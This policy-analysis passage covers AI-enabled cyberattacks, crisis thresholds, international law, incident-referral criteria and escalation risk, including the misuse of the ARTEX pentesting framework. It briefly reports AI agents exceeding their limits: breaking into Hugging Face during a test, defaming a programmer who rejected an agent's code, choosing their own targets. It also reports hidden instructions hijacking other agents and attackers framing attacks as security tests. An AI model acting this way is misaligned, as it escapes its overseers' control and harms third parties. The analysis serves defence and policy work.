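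Participants had no agreed triggers for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A government sees crime on this scale as many separate incidents, few of which would justify a Cabinet meeting. Participants had to decide at what pace and scale the attacks stopped being routine. They also lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, and depended on the developer's own account of what its model could do.

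The government's support for FlowGPT made the decision harder. Acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and damaging a company that the state had funded. A government in that position has a motive to set the threshold for a crisis too high, which is a good reason to set it before anyone knows whose model will be involved. Participants wanted thresholds agreed in advance. All three groups played without them and lost time as a result, but the exercises do not show whether having them would have led to better decisions.

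*Responding to AI-Enabled Cybercrime* (Huang, 2026) describes an exercise in Singapore in October 2025 in which participants from government, critical infrastructure, business and universities faced a breach at one company that grew into disruption of essential services. They first settled who had the authority to decide. They considered early signs of an intrusion insufficient reason to involve outside bodies, and typically waited until signs accumulated or the effects spread beyond one organisation or sector. They treated naming the attacker as a policy choice and put containment first.

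Waiting for more signs avoids false alarms, but AI can shorten the time between the first sign and widespread damage. Huang proposes adding steps between routine handling and an emergency. Companies could share information early, a sector could coordinate its defences, and the government could become involved without automatically making an announcement or using emergency powers. These steps might also have helped the officials in RAND's exercises by letting them start work before they agreed on whether to call the situation a crisis.

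### Intervention, force and armed attack

International law distinguishes several levels of hostile act by a state, and three matter most here. The lowest is unlawful intervention, in which a state coerces another over something the victim is entitled to decide for itself, such as its elections or health policy. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set out this test in 1986 in Nicaragua v. United States. Espionage alone does not normally meet it, because copying files does not compel anyone to do anything. Attacks on hospitals can meet the test. In 2022 Britain's attorney general, Suella Braverman, said that a state would breach the rule by coercively preventing another from providing essential medical services.

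Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force. Under the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The manual suggests considering how severe, immediate and direct the harm is, how far the operation intruded into protected systems, and whether it had a military character. Code that makes a dam release its water and drown people would therefore be a use of force, just as blowing up the dam would.

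Article 51 of the UN Charter allows the victim of an armed attack, the gravest form of force, to defend itself by force. The ICJ used scale and effects to distinguish an armed attack from lesser uses of force. The United States rejects that distinction and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force, so it could agree with an ally on every fact and still disagree about whether a military response is lawful. Even after an armed attack, self-defence must be necessary and proportionate.

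If an incident falls short of an armed attack, a government can still take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. It can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break an obligation to the other state but are lawful when used to make that state stop or repair its own breach. Countermeasures must not involve force.

The test is hardest to apply when nobody dies and nothing breaks. Lawyers disagree about whether wiping a country's bank records could be a use of force, and France said in 2019 that it did not rule this out for operations without physical effects. Outbreaks present a different difficulty. A state that deliberately releases a deadly pathogen in another country could clearly commit an armed attack, but it is much harder to describe a laboratory accident that way, however many people die. (A government can ask the UN Security Council to investigate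 a suspected breach of the Biological Weapons Convention without claiming that anyone has attacked it.)

### What NATO and the nuclear states have said

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept states that one malicious cyber operation, or several taken together, could amount to an armed attack. The members decide case by case whether to invoke Article 5, and each chooses what help to give, so invoking it does not commit any member to go to war. In 2022 Albania considered invoking Article 5 after a cyberattack that it attributed to Iran, but broke off diplomatic relations instead.

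NATO has been equally flexible about biological weapons. In March 2022 its leaders warned that Russian use of chemical or biological weapons in Ukraine would have "severe consequences", but did not specify them. The nuclear states' declarations are also vague, some deliberately.

| State and text | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Nuclear Posture Review (2022) | Not named, but nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range" of other strategic attacks | Not singled out; the same wording applies |
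| Russia, principles of nuclear deterrence (2024) | May consider nuclear use if an enemy disrupts critical sites that its nuclear forces need in order to respond | May consider nuclear use after any attack with weapons of mass destruction on Russia or its allies |
| China, long-standing declared policy | No first use of nuclear weapons in any circumstances | The same |
| Britain, Integrated Review (2021) | May review its promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states if new technologies have an impact comparable to weapons of mass destruction | May review the same promise if the biological threat makes it necessary |
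| France, long-standing declared policy | Nuclear weapons protect "vital interests", which it does not define | The same |
| India, nuclear doctrine (2003) | Not covered | Keeps the option of nuclear retaliation after a major attack |

None of these texts specifies how many deaths or which networks would meet its threshold. Russia's wording on cyberattacks matters most for an intrusion because it concerns the ability to launch a nuclear response, so an intruder could approach that threshold without hurting anyone. Most of the texts are also written with an identifiable enemy in mind, so they give little guidance on an attack by an unknown party or an uncontrolled agent.

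### When a state answers for a company's AI agent

The legal tests apply to states, but private companies run most AI agents. The usual starting point is the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for the acts of its army and intelligence services even when they exceed their instructions, so a government could not disown a military AI agent merely by showing that the agent had gone beyond its task. In *When AI Agents Attack*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) agree that states remain responsible for the cyber operations they deploy. But they warn that responsibility becomes much harder to determine when an agent picks its own targets or takes an operation beyond its original limits.

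A state is responsible for what a private company's AI agent does if the state directed or controlled the company's conduct. The ICJ applied a demanding version of this test in the Nicaragua case. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but the court did not hold it responsible for their abuses because Washington lacked effective control over the operations in question. By the same reasoning, a subsidy or defence contract would not make a government responsible for an AI developer's agent breaking into a network, but ordering the break-in would. A state can also become responsible by adopting an act as its own afterwards, as the ICJ found Iran had done after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

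A state that did not direct or control an attack may still have failed in due diligence. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters, because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. The equivalent would be if a government learned that an AI agent in one of its data centres was attacking foreign hospitals, could have it shut down, and did nothing. The government would be responsible for its inaction but not for the attack, so the victim would have grounds for countermeasures but not, on that basis alone, for self-defence. France accepts that due diligence is binding in cyberspace, while Britain doubts that states have yet established such a rule.

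A government is normally not responsible if it neither directed the company nor knew what the company's agent was doing. On the published facts, the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal is such a case, because nothing suggests that American officials ordered it or knew of it at the time. The victim state can still pursue the company under its own law and ask the company's government for help. If that government refuses to act once it knows, the question becomes whether it met its duty of due diligence. The date officials learned of an agent's behaviour can therefore matter as much as the date of the attack.

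European rules may not produce the records needed to establish these facts. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, where some of the most consequential agents may emerge. The Act also does not treat agents as a separate category. European certification mostly assesses a product before it goes on sale, but an agent can behave differently once it has new tools and data. Csernatoni and Pawlak also think the rules put too much weight on developers and too little on the organisations that use agents.

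Recommended measures include logging what agents do, monitoring them while they run, and creating shared channels for reporting strange behaviour. Logs could show whether a person ordered an attack, and reports could show when a government learned of it. It can also be hard to identify who is behind an agent. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about 17,000 people were behind more than 1.5 million accounts. But better European records would not help much if the agent ran in a country that refused to share its records.

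### Criteria for asking other countries for help

Even when no state is responsible for an incident, one government may be unable to contain it alone. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for deciding when to involve other countries. The paper calls this "escalation", meaning passing a problem upwards, but "referral" is less confusing because the aim is to cooperate, not to intensify a conflict. The test's eight criteria form a sequence that ends in referral, an alert to other countries, or no international action.

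1. Was AI a cause? Assessors drop the case if they are fairly confident that it was not, and keep it open provisionally if they are unsure.
2. Is the case in scope? Some laws exclude military systems, but Gomez and colleagues propose no exclusions.
3. Does it require immediate referral? It does if an AI system gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone stole the parameters of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or if a developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or stop its system.
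4. Is it part of a pattern? Assessors combine incidents that share a cause and fall within about 30, 60 or 90 days of each other, depending on the type of cause.
5. How bad is the harm? Harm at either of the top two levels of a five-level scale leads to referral.
6. Does it cross borders? Confirmed harm in two countries leads to referral. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if containing it requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible.
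7. Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? If so, assessors refer the case even though the incident is no longer spreading.
8. Was it a near miss? An alert follows if the harm would have been severe and the same failure could affect other developers' systems or other countries.

The criteria omit the attacker's intent because assessors can rarely determine it in the first hours. The World Health Organization's rules offer a precedent, since they require notification of a single case of smallpox whether it is natural or deliberate.

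The immediate triggers address a weakness in existing law. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, generally treats the theft of a model's parameters as a critical incident only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. But the developer who discovers the theft cannot see what the thieves do next. Legal wording also causes delay. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado cite the AI Act's category of infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which officials could hardly assess during an emergency. They suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand. The EU's rules for banks already include measurable criteria, such as an outage of more than 24 hours or more than 100,000 affected clients.

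Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented incidents, with variations. Five led to referral:

- the GTG-1002 spying campaign;
- the mass production of sexualised images with xAI's Grok model;
- psychological harm among chatbot users;
- a Russian influence campaign;
- a network of websites that fed Russian propaganda into AI training data.

Two incidents led to alerts: an exposed database at Moltbook, and an agent that publicly defamed a programmer who had rejected its code.

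The other three incidents led to no international action. The first was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. The second was the Israeli army's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza. The third was a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities. This was a missed chance to detect the attack, which AI did not cause.

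Two of the decisions to discard a case seem inconsistent with the criteria. Under the criteria, a case should stay open when AI's role is unclear, yet Gomez and colleagues discarded the ricin plot. A government should not drop a suspected biological plot just because it cannot prove that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues also say they exclude no domains, but they discarded the Israeli case because it was military, even though they estimated its harm as the highest of the ten. They do ask whether such cases should go to another body. They also chose the incidents and applied the criteria themselves, without the time pressure of a real emergency, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results.

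### One hospital outage, changed one fact at a time

In a hypothetical case, criminals use an AI model to write attack code that shuts down a hospital's records system for two days. Staff postpone operations, but nobody suffers serious harm, and technicians restore everything from backups. The attack has ended, did not affect other countries, and resembles no recent incident. Under the criteria, this case needs no international action. Each row of the table changes one fact in the case to show which facts matter for which threshold.

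| Changed fact | Result under the criteria | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| None | No international action | A crime, with no state responsible |
| Several patients die | Referral, because the harm is severe | A graver crime, but still not an attack by a state |
| The attacker is an AI agent that its developer cannot stop | Immediate referral | A state that knows and fails to act may breach due diligence |
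| The same AI tool caused four other outages in the country in the past 30 days | Joint assessment of all five; referral if the combined harm is severe | No change unless a state was behind them |
| A clinic abroad also postpones appointments | Referral, because two countries have suffered harm | The other country can bring its own criminal case |
| Staff barely stop the attack from disabling ventilators, and the method would work elsewhere | Alert | No change |
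| A foreign intelligence service ordered the attack | No international action | Possibly unlawful intervention; very unlikely to be an armed attack |

The involvement of a foreign intelligence service changes the legal position most, but it doesn't affect the criteria. It could also matter greatly for the political threshold. If the government had promised to respond to any state attack on a hospital, it would have to act or explain why not, although international law would still rule out force. Two changes together can matter more than either alone. If the foreign service's attack also killed several patients, the government could plausibly call it a use of force, and its lawyers would have to consider whether it was an armed attack.

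Under the criteria, a few postponed appointments at the foreign clinic lead to referral, just as several deaths at home would, because any confirmed harm in a second country is enough. Online crime routinely crosses borders, so an international body that applied this rule literally could receive far more cases than it could handle. Requiring a minimum level of harm in the second country would help, except where the incident is still spreading.

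### Publishing the threshold or leaving it vague

When thresholds are published, officials spend less time debating what they face, allies know when to expect a request for help, and a rival is less likely to cross a line by mistake. Chatham House, the British policy institute, argues that agreeing on coordination protocols in advance may also keep one crisis from growing into several. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to promote red lines against autonomous cyber operations that target hospitals, other civilian infrastructure or nuclear command systems, but they think this can work only if credible deterrence backs it.

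A precise threshold also lets an attacker work out how much harm it can do without provoking a response. If a government promised to retaliate for hospital outages of more than 24 hours, an attacker could restore the systems after 23. Under the pattern rule of Gomez and colleagues, it could leave 40 days between attacks that share a technical cause, so that assessors would consider each one alone. Attackers may also dispute what a threshold covers. In June 2021 President Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 critical sectors, including food and agriculture, that Biden said should be off limits to cyberattacks. Three months later, criminals attacked a farm cooperative in Iowa and reportedly told it that it was too small to count as critical.

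A public promise can also put pressure on a leader to take action they would rather avoid. In August 2012 President Barack Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a "red line". A year later, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and he had to choose between a military strike he was reluctant to order and an apparent retreat. He asked Congress to authorise a strike, then accepted a Russian proposal to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons. Critics thought this weakened later American threats, while supporters pointed out that the threat had helped remove most of the stockpile. The decision could be harder after an AI-enabled incident, because a leader might have to keep the promise before investigators knew who was responsible.

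Vagueness is also risky, because an attacker who does not know where the threshold lies may cross it while trying to stay below it. The best compromise is to be precise about the operational threshold and more flexible about the political one. A government loses little by agreeing that an outage at five hospitals will trigger a Cabinet meeting, because a meeting does not commit it to any action abroad. It can also keep most of the figures confidential. In public, it can name the targets it will protect and say that it will count repeated small attacks together, without specifying how or when it will respond.

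A government can tell from experience whether its thresholds are in the wrong place. If outages keep ending just before a published time limit, attackers have probably adapted to it. If officials repeatedly decide that a serious incident narrowly fails to qualify, they may be avoiding a commitment they no longer want to keep. If the Cabinet is still debating whether an incident counts as an attack while more hospitals lose their records, it should take the no-regret measures before the legal question is settled.

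## Responding to a cyber attack: when retaliation escalates

Few cyber attacks legally count as armed attacks, so ministers usually choose between repairing the damage, accusing the attacker, imposing economic penalties and launching a cyber operation of their own. Research on past incidents suggests that these responses rarely lead to war. But nearly all of those incidents were mild, and people rather than AI agents carried them out.

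### The options, from repair to armed force

The responses in the table become more severe from top to bottom, and most of them also require firmer knowledge of the attacker.

| Response | What it can achieve | Main risk | What the government must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair and containment | Removes the intruder and closes the flaw | Outages; the intruder learns that defenders have noticed | How the attack worked |
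| Private warning to a suspected government | Lets that government stop or explain without losing face | It may ignore the warning and learn how investigators traced the attack | Which government to ask |
| Public accusation | Alerts other victims and rallies allies | Leaders find it hard to retreat if the evidence changes | Who did it, with evidence fit to publish |
| Sanctions, criminal charges, expulsions | Punish particular people or organisations | The other side answers in kind | Who took part |
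| Counter-intrusion into the attacker's servers | Interrupts an attack in progress | The servers may belong to somebody innocent | Which machines the attacker uses, and who else uses them |
| Cyber retaliation against other targets | Imposes a cost | Damage may spread; the operation uses up secret access | Which government is responsible |
| Armed force | Destroys equipment or kills the people behind the attack | War | Which government is responsible, and whether the law permits force |

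Governments usually combine several responses to a cyber attack. After Russian intelligence used software made by SolarWinds to enter American government networks, the United States publicly blamed Russia in April 2021, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. Russia expelled ten American diplomats in return. The American measures expressed disapproval and penalized Russia, but only repairs to the networks could remove the intruders.

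Counter-intrusion can delay an adversary. During the November 2018 US congressional elections, US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, reportedly cut the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that spread political propaganda online. By the time the company could reconnect, Americans had voted.

A cyber operation can also replace a more violent response. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, and Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead. The immediate crisis passed, though nobody can show that the cyber operation was the reason.

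Armed responses to hacking are very rare. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so the case is weak evidence of whether a state at peace would respond to a cyber attack with military force.

### Why cyber operations have rarely led to war

*Cyber Strategy* (Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, 2018) covers 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and finds little escalation. Only 11 of the operations, about 6 percent, won a concession from the target. An earlier study by Valeriano and Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states engaged in cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011.

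In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan attribute this restraint to the nature of cyber operations, whose effects are usually limited. An attacker can disrupt a bank's website for a day, but the bank recovers, and the government has no physical destruction to avenge. Serious operations also take months to prepare, so a government that wants to retaliate forcefully right away may be unable to.

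Secrecy also helps prevent escalation. If neither the public nor other governments know about an intrusion, leaders can ignore it without looking weak. Spy services have their own reason to avoid destructive attacks, because wiping a ministry's computers would end their access to its emails.

Governments sometimes retaliate for cyber attacks, usually with cyber attacks of their own. After the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges, hackers linked to Iran disrupted American banks' websites and, in August 2012, wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Analysts widely interpret these attacks as retaliation. The conflict escalated by spreading to companies and countries that Stuxnet had not targeted, but it did not become a war.

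Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, writes that cyber conflicts have grown more severe and spread to new targets, but governments have mostly kept their retaliation within cyberspace, apart from some arrests and sanctions. Researchers use the term "firebreak" for this kind of barrier between one type of conflict and another.

### What people choose in experiments

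One possible cause of the firebreak is that people regard a cyber attack as different in kind from a bombing, even if the damage is the same. Kreps and Schneider (2019), in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, tested this in survey experiments with Americans. They described cyber, conventional or nuclear attacks and compared the retaliation that respondents supported. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack, even when they judged the attacks similar in magnitude.

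Deaths can weaken this restraint. In *Warring from the Virtual to the Real* (2017), Kreps and Das varied the consequences of a cyber attack and whether both main parties agreed on who was responsible. Support for retaliatory air strikes was much higher when the attack killed Americans than when it caused economic harm. Agreement between the parties raised support by less, but for a wider range of responses. A government whose opposition publicly accepts the evidence may therefore face more pressure to act, even if nobody has died.

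An attacker can also influence the response by making its role deniable. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, studied this with 735 cadets at the US Military Academy, most of whom were due to become army officers within two years. The cadets read about an attack in Somalia that caused casualties among four American soldiers and eight civilians. The researchers randomly varied two facts:

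- the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor;
- the attack was either an armed attack or a cyberattack.

Each cadet then chose one response from a list that included armed force, a cyber operation, sanctions and doing nothing. The list also let cadets target either the insurgents or the state behind them. Sukin and Hedgecock treat an attack as more deniable if it uses cyber means or insurgents. Deniability is different from uncertainty about who was responsible, because a state can deny an attack that everyone knows it ordered.

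Cadets were more likely to prefer an escalatory response after a more deniable attack, but the response they preferred was less intense. Sukin and Hedgecock explain this by comparing escalation to climbing a ladder, where a step near the bottom carries little risk but each step near the top could start a war. Answering a cyberattack with a small armed raid is an escalation, but the result is still milder than an exchange of air strikes in which neither side escalates.

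The coding may account for part of this result. A response counted as escalatory if it moved from cyber means to armed force, or from the insurgents to their sponsor. An armed attack by Iran's own army was already at the top of both scales, so cadets who read about one had little room to escalate. Those who read about a cyberattack by sponsored insurgents could escalate in either way. Cadets are more hawkish than civilians, so the experiment is better evidence about the difference between conditions than about how often real officers would escalate.

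Of the 245 cadets who read about insurgents with no named sponsor, 58 percent thought a state was behind them, which matters for any government facing an anonymous attack. Iran was the most common guess, chosen 44 times, followed by China with 29. The story gave the cadets some reason for suspicion, because the insurgents had crossed the border into Somalia, but nothing in it pointed to either country.

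Together, the experiments suggest that the firebreak exists but can fail. Sukin and Hedgecock also cite research suggesting that the public may demand similar responses to cyber and physical attacks because it cannot easily tell them apart. A leader may be able to exploit this confusion by satisfying demands for revenge with a cyber operation that does little damage. None of these experiments put respondents in the position of a cabinet that would face the consequences of its decision.

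### What the record leaves out

The incident data contain almost no attacks that killed many people. In 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, and a hospital trust later found that the resulting delay had contributed to one patient's death. No state claimed the attack, and there was no clear evidence that one had ordered it.

Even if none of 192 similar and independent operations led to war, the risk per operation could plausibly be as high as about 1.6 percent, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the number of operations. That is reassuring about another theft of files, but it is not an estimate of the risk from an attack that poisons a city's water, because the data include no such attacks.

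Attackers also consider the risk of retaliation when they choose targets. A government that expects air strikes if it shuts down a rival's hospitals may decide not to, so the record may lack the severe attacks most likely to provoke retaliation. Their absence suggests that deterrence works, but it is not evidence that victims would tolerate such attacks. Researchers can also count only what becomes public, so secret retaliation would make a cyber conflict look calmer than it was.

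The record therefore suggests only that a government that suffers espionage or a brief disruption can usually respond in kind, or not respond, without starting a war. AI could change this only if it produced attacks unlike those in the record or made leaders respond differently to familiar ones.

### The ARTEX intrusions into American agencies

By August 2026, attackers were using a new tool called ARTEX to carry out familiar kinds of attack. A developer who uses the name Autumn-27 had released it in July for authorised security tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so it sends instructions to outside models, which look for weaknesses, exploit them and move deeper into a network. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies were already circulating.

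TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* describes an intrusion into a system that the CIA and other American intelligence agencies use to analyse public information. The intruders took data but, according to officials, did not reach classified material. The New York Times reported that early signs, including the use of ARTEX, pointed to China.

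On 4 December the newspaper reported that officials had become "more confident" that hackers affiliated with China were responsible. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) summarises the report, which also covered intrusions into the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. But it was unclear how serious the breaches were or whether they went beyond the opportunistic probing that American agencies had seen before.

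This was still a suspicion, and by that evening none of the agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible. A Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), also said only that officials suspected the hackers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American civilian networks, declined to comment to Reuters. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy accused others of spreading disinformation and called for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity.

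CISA had made a firmer but narrower statement on 30 November, when it said it had responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure operators. CISA named no victims and blamed no country. Its alert therefore confirms that attackers were using such tools against the American government, but not that China broke into the CIA's system.

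The use of ARTEX is weak evidence against China because criminals use it too. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven members of a gang that had attacked more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. Finding a Chinese AI model in an intruder's logs would not prove that China was responsible either. The FBI found that ARTEX users most often chose models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which are cheap and show no obvious safeguards when a user presents an attack as a security test. Officials may have better evidence that they have not published.

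President Trump had already played down such attacks. In November he said of recent disruptions, "It's life." In a television interview shortly before he met President Xi Jinping of China that month, he said, "We spy on China; they spy on us." Both remarks came before the report of 4 December, so neither was a considered response to the officials' growing confidence.

His attitude fits Lonergan and Lonergan's explanation for restraint. A leader who calls an intrusion ordinary espionage has nothing to retaliate for and can keep negotiating. Even his critics asked for better defences rather than retaliation. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called on the administration to rebuild CISA, which had lost many staff to job cuts.

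Dismissing an intrusion is also risky. The intruder may conclude that the United States would tolerate a more damaging operation, and a president who has dismissed several intrusions will find it harder to explain why the next one is different. He could reduce this danger by saying that he tolerates espionage but would not tolerate the destruction of data. The suspected intrusions followed the historical pattern, at least up to early December, but they were an easy test of it because nobody had reported lasting damage from them.

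### Whether faster attacks leave less time to think

AI could raise the risk of escalation by making attacks faster. The FBI reported that some intruders using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft thought this could take minutes against a poorly defended target. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems said that an alert may arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour.

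These figures describe the time available for containment. A government must disconnect a server within minutes to save its data, but it can decide on sanctions a month later. Speed therefore increases the risk of escalation mainly if officials treat both decisions as equally urgent, for example by letting software launch a counter-intrusion as soon as it detects an attack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA advises organisations to choose in advance who may contain an intrusion. A government can authorise those people to disconnect its own machines without authorising them to attack someone else's.

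Lohn expects AI to shorten the technical warning of an attack. But officials also get warning from political tension, public statements and troop movements, which AI is less likely to speed up because they depend on people and physical equipment. He says speed could also calm a crisis. Today a military that might need to disable a rival's network must often break in well beforehand, and the rival may discover the intrusion at the worst moment. If AI lets the military gain access quickly when needed, it has less reason to break in early.

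### More attackers and more chances of a mistake

The evidence that AI increases the number of attackers is better. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complex attacks against several targets at once. The South Korean gang took about 8.2 million records. Automated tools are also good at finding old or neglected systems, such as supplier websites, that skilled hackers previously had no time to examine.

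Most of these attacks will be too small to cause an international crisis, but the more attacks there are, the more likely it is that at least one will cause one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attack in 1,000 does enough damage to provoke a response outside cyberspace. With 100 independent attacks a year, the chance that at least one does that much damage is about 10 percent. With 1,000 attacks, it is about 63 percent.

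| Attacks in a year | Share that provoke a wider response | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 18% |

The last row covers the case where AI mainly adds petty criminals. Even if the average attack becomes a fifth as likely to provoke a wider response, ten times as many attacks nearly double the yearly risk. Lohn makes the same argument without numbers. He thinks AI is more likely to increase the number of attacks than their severity, and that governments might respond outside cyberspace to the volume alone. But easier cyber attacks would also make cyber retaliation easier, which could keep more conflicts within cyberspace.

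Additional attackers also make it easier for states to deny their own attacks. If governments respond as the cadets did, deniable attacks will provoke more frequent but milder escalation. That is tolerable for one incident, but over many incidents, small steps could take two governments further than either would have gone at once, especially if each remembers only the other's steps.

### Losing control of an operation

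The historical explanation for restraint assumes that people decide what an operation does. An intelligence officer can decide not to damage a network because she wants to keep reading its emails. An AI agent that has only a technical goal may not consider the value of keeping that access. Developers can also lose track of what their agents are doing, as happened when agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

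A military might accept the risk of letting an AI agent work alone because messages between an attacker and its software can alert the defenders. Lohn warns that governments may also delegate decisions for speed or scale, even where the agent makes worse decisions than people would. Current models also struggle to predict how people will react to the models' actions. An attacker could also hide instructions in material that someone else's agent reads, and so make an otherwise harmless agent help with the attack.

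NotPetya is one precedent for a cyber operation that spread far beyond its target, although it did not involve AI. Russian military intelligence released this malicious software in June 2017 to attack Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world and caused damage that the White House estimated at $10 billion. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia eight months later, and American sanctions followed. The episode shows that governments can tolerate a very expensive mistake, but nobody knows whether they would have been as patient if it had killed thousands of people.

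Lohn also considers whether AI could restore some control. If both sides used similar AI systems to predict how the other would respond, they might avoid some misunderstandings. But an aggressor could use the same predictions to go as far as possible without triggering escalation, and a small error would then trigger it. He considers it unwise to hand such decisions to AI models while adversaries can manipulate them.

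### Whether AI makes attacks more damaging

The strongest argument that AI will not transform conflict between states comes from *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026). Maschmeyer accepts that AI makes attackers more efficient, meaning they can do more with less. But he finds little evidence that it makes capable states more effective, meaning more reliable at achieving a desired effect without detection.

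He reasons that attackers depend on deception, while defenders depend on detection. Language models are good at finding patterns in large amounts of data, which helps defenders, but poor at inventing the original tricks an intruder needs against an alert opponent. The most valuable targets also tend to have large networks, which give the defenders' AI more data. AI should therefore help attackers most against small organisations with weak security, and least against well-defended states.

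CrowdStrike found that a Chinese espionage group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. In another ARTEX campaign, intruders tried to reach more than 2,250 customer networks through a backup service, and the security company Huntress found that they had compromised at least 162. If the investigators found every victim, the success rates were roughly 4 and 7 percent. CISA says that such tools add speed and scale but use familiar techniques against familiar flaws. They also generate noisy traffic that defenders can detect.

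A low success rate is less reassuring when the attacker does not care which targets it reaches. A spy service that wants secrets from any of 200 foreign ministries and companies may be satisfied with breaking into nine. Hindustan Times reports that American officials and experts found it unusual for so many intrusions to succeed in different places at once.

Newer tests also challenge Maschmeyer's argument, which rests largely on evidence up to early 2025. The models that broke through AISI's simulated network apparently overcame stronger barriers than he expected, but they did not have to avoid detection because no defenders were watching. His claim about detection has held up better. In experiments by Balassone and colleagues, AI defenders stopped or stalled AI attackers on the better protected network. He also says his argument depends on defenders adopting AI and repairing flaws quickly,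 and on language models remaining the main kind of AI.

Even if his argument is correct, a state that finds cyber attacks increasingly difficult may save its best access for one dramatic strike, which could do more damage than the state intended. There would be fewer attacks, but they would be the kind most likely to cause inadvertent escalation.

If he is wrong, and AI lets attackers reliably defeat strong defences, cyber threats could become useful for coercion. Most past operations gained nothing, partly because a defender who knows what is coming can usually prevent it. Lohn points out that an attacker with a large enough advantage could name its target and still succeed. A government might then have to disconnect a power station because of a threat alone, or strike first to remove the threat.

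Among the ways AI might change cyber conflict, making attacks more damaging has the least evidence behind it but would matter most. Kreps and Das found that deaths sharply increase support for air strikes. Governments' past restraint offers no guide to how they would respond to a cyber attack that kills thousands. Lohn lists 44 ways AI may affect cyber conflict and concludes that neither attackers nor defenders benefit from all of them, though he regards each assessment as preliminary. A government choosing a response should consider the damage and who controlled the operation, and give little weight to the attacker's use of AI in itself.

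### Imposing costs without knowing on whom

Cyber exercises that CSIS ran in 2025 and the ARTEX intrusions both raise the problem of how to penalize an attacker before anyone knows who it is. A government that is not confident enough of the culprit's identity to retaliate still needs some other way to respond.

A government responding to a cyber attack can begin with measures that make the attack harder for anyone to carry out. If defenders publish the technical details of an attack and repair the flaw, the attacker has to find another way in. In December 2023 the FBI got a court's permission to remove malicious software from hundreds of American routers that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had used to hide its traffic. The operation would have worked equally well if another group had controlled the routers. Such measures disrupt the attacker without entering a foreign network, though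 the attacker can usually replace what it lost.

A government can also punish the people it has identified without claiming to know who gave the orders. The European Union, for example, can freeze the assets of people and organisations over cyberattacks, and its rules distinguish this from holding a state responsible. It first used these sanctions in July 2020, against six people and three organisations. The sanctions do not require proof that a government was involved, but the government concerned may still see them as an accusation, particularly if they target its military officers.

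Counter-intrusion is harder to justify when the attacker hasn't been identified. Defenders may know which server is sending attack commands but not who owns it or what else it does. The attacker may have hijacked it from a hospital in a third country. If the attack is still causing serious damage, officials may decide to interrupt it anyway. They should then choose the least disruptive action that will stop the traffic and plan how to reverse it. If the attack is over, they gain little by breaking into the server before they know more.

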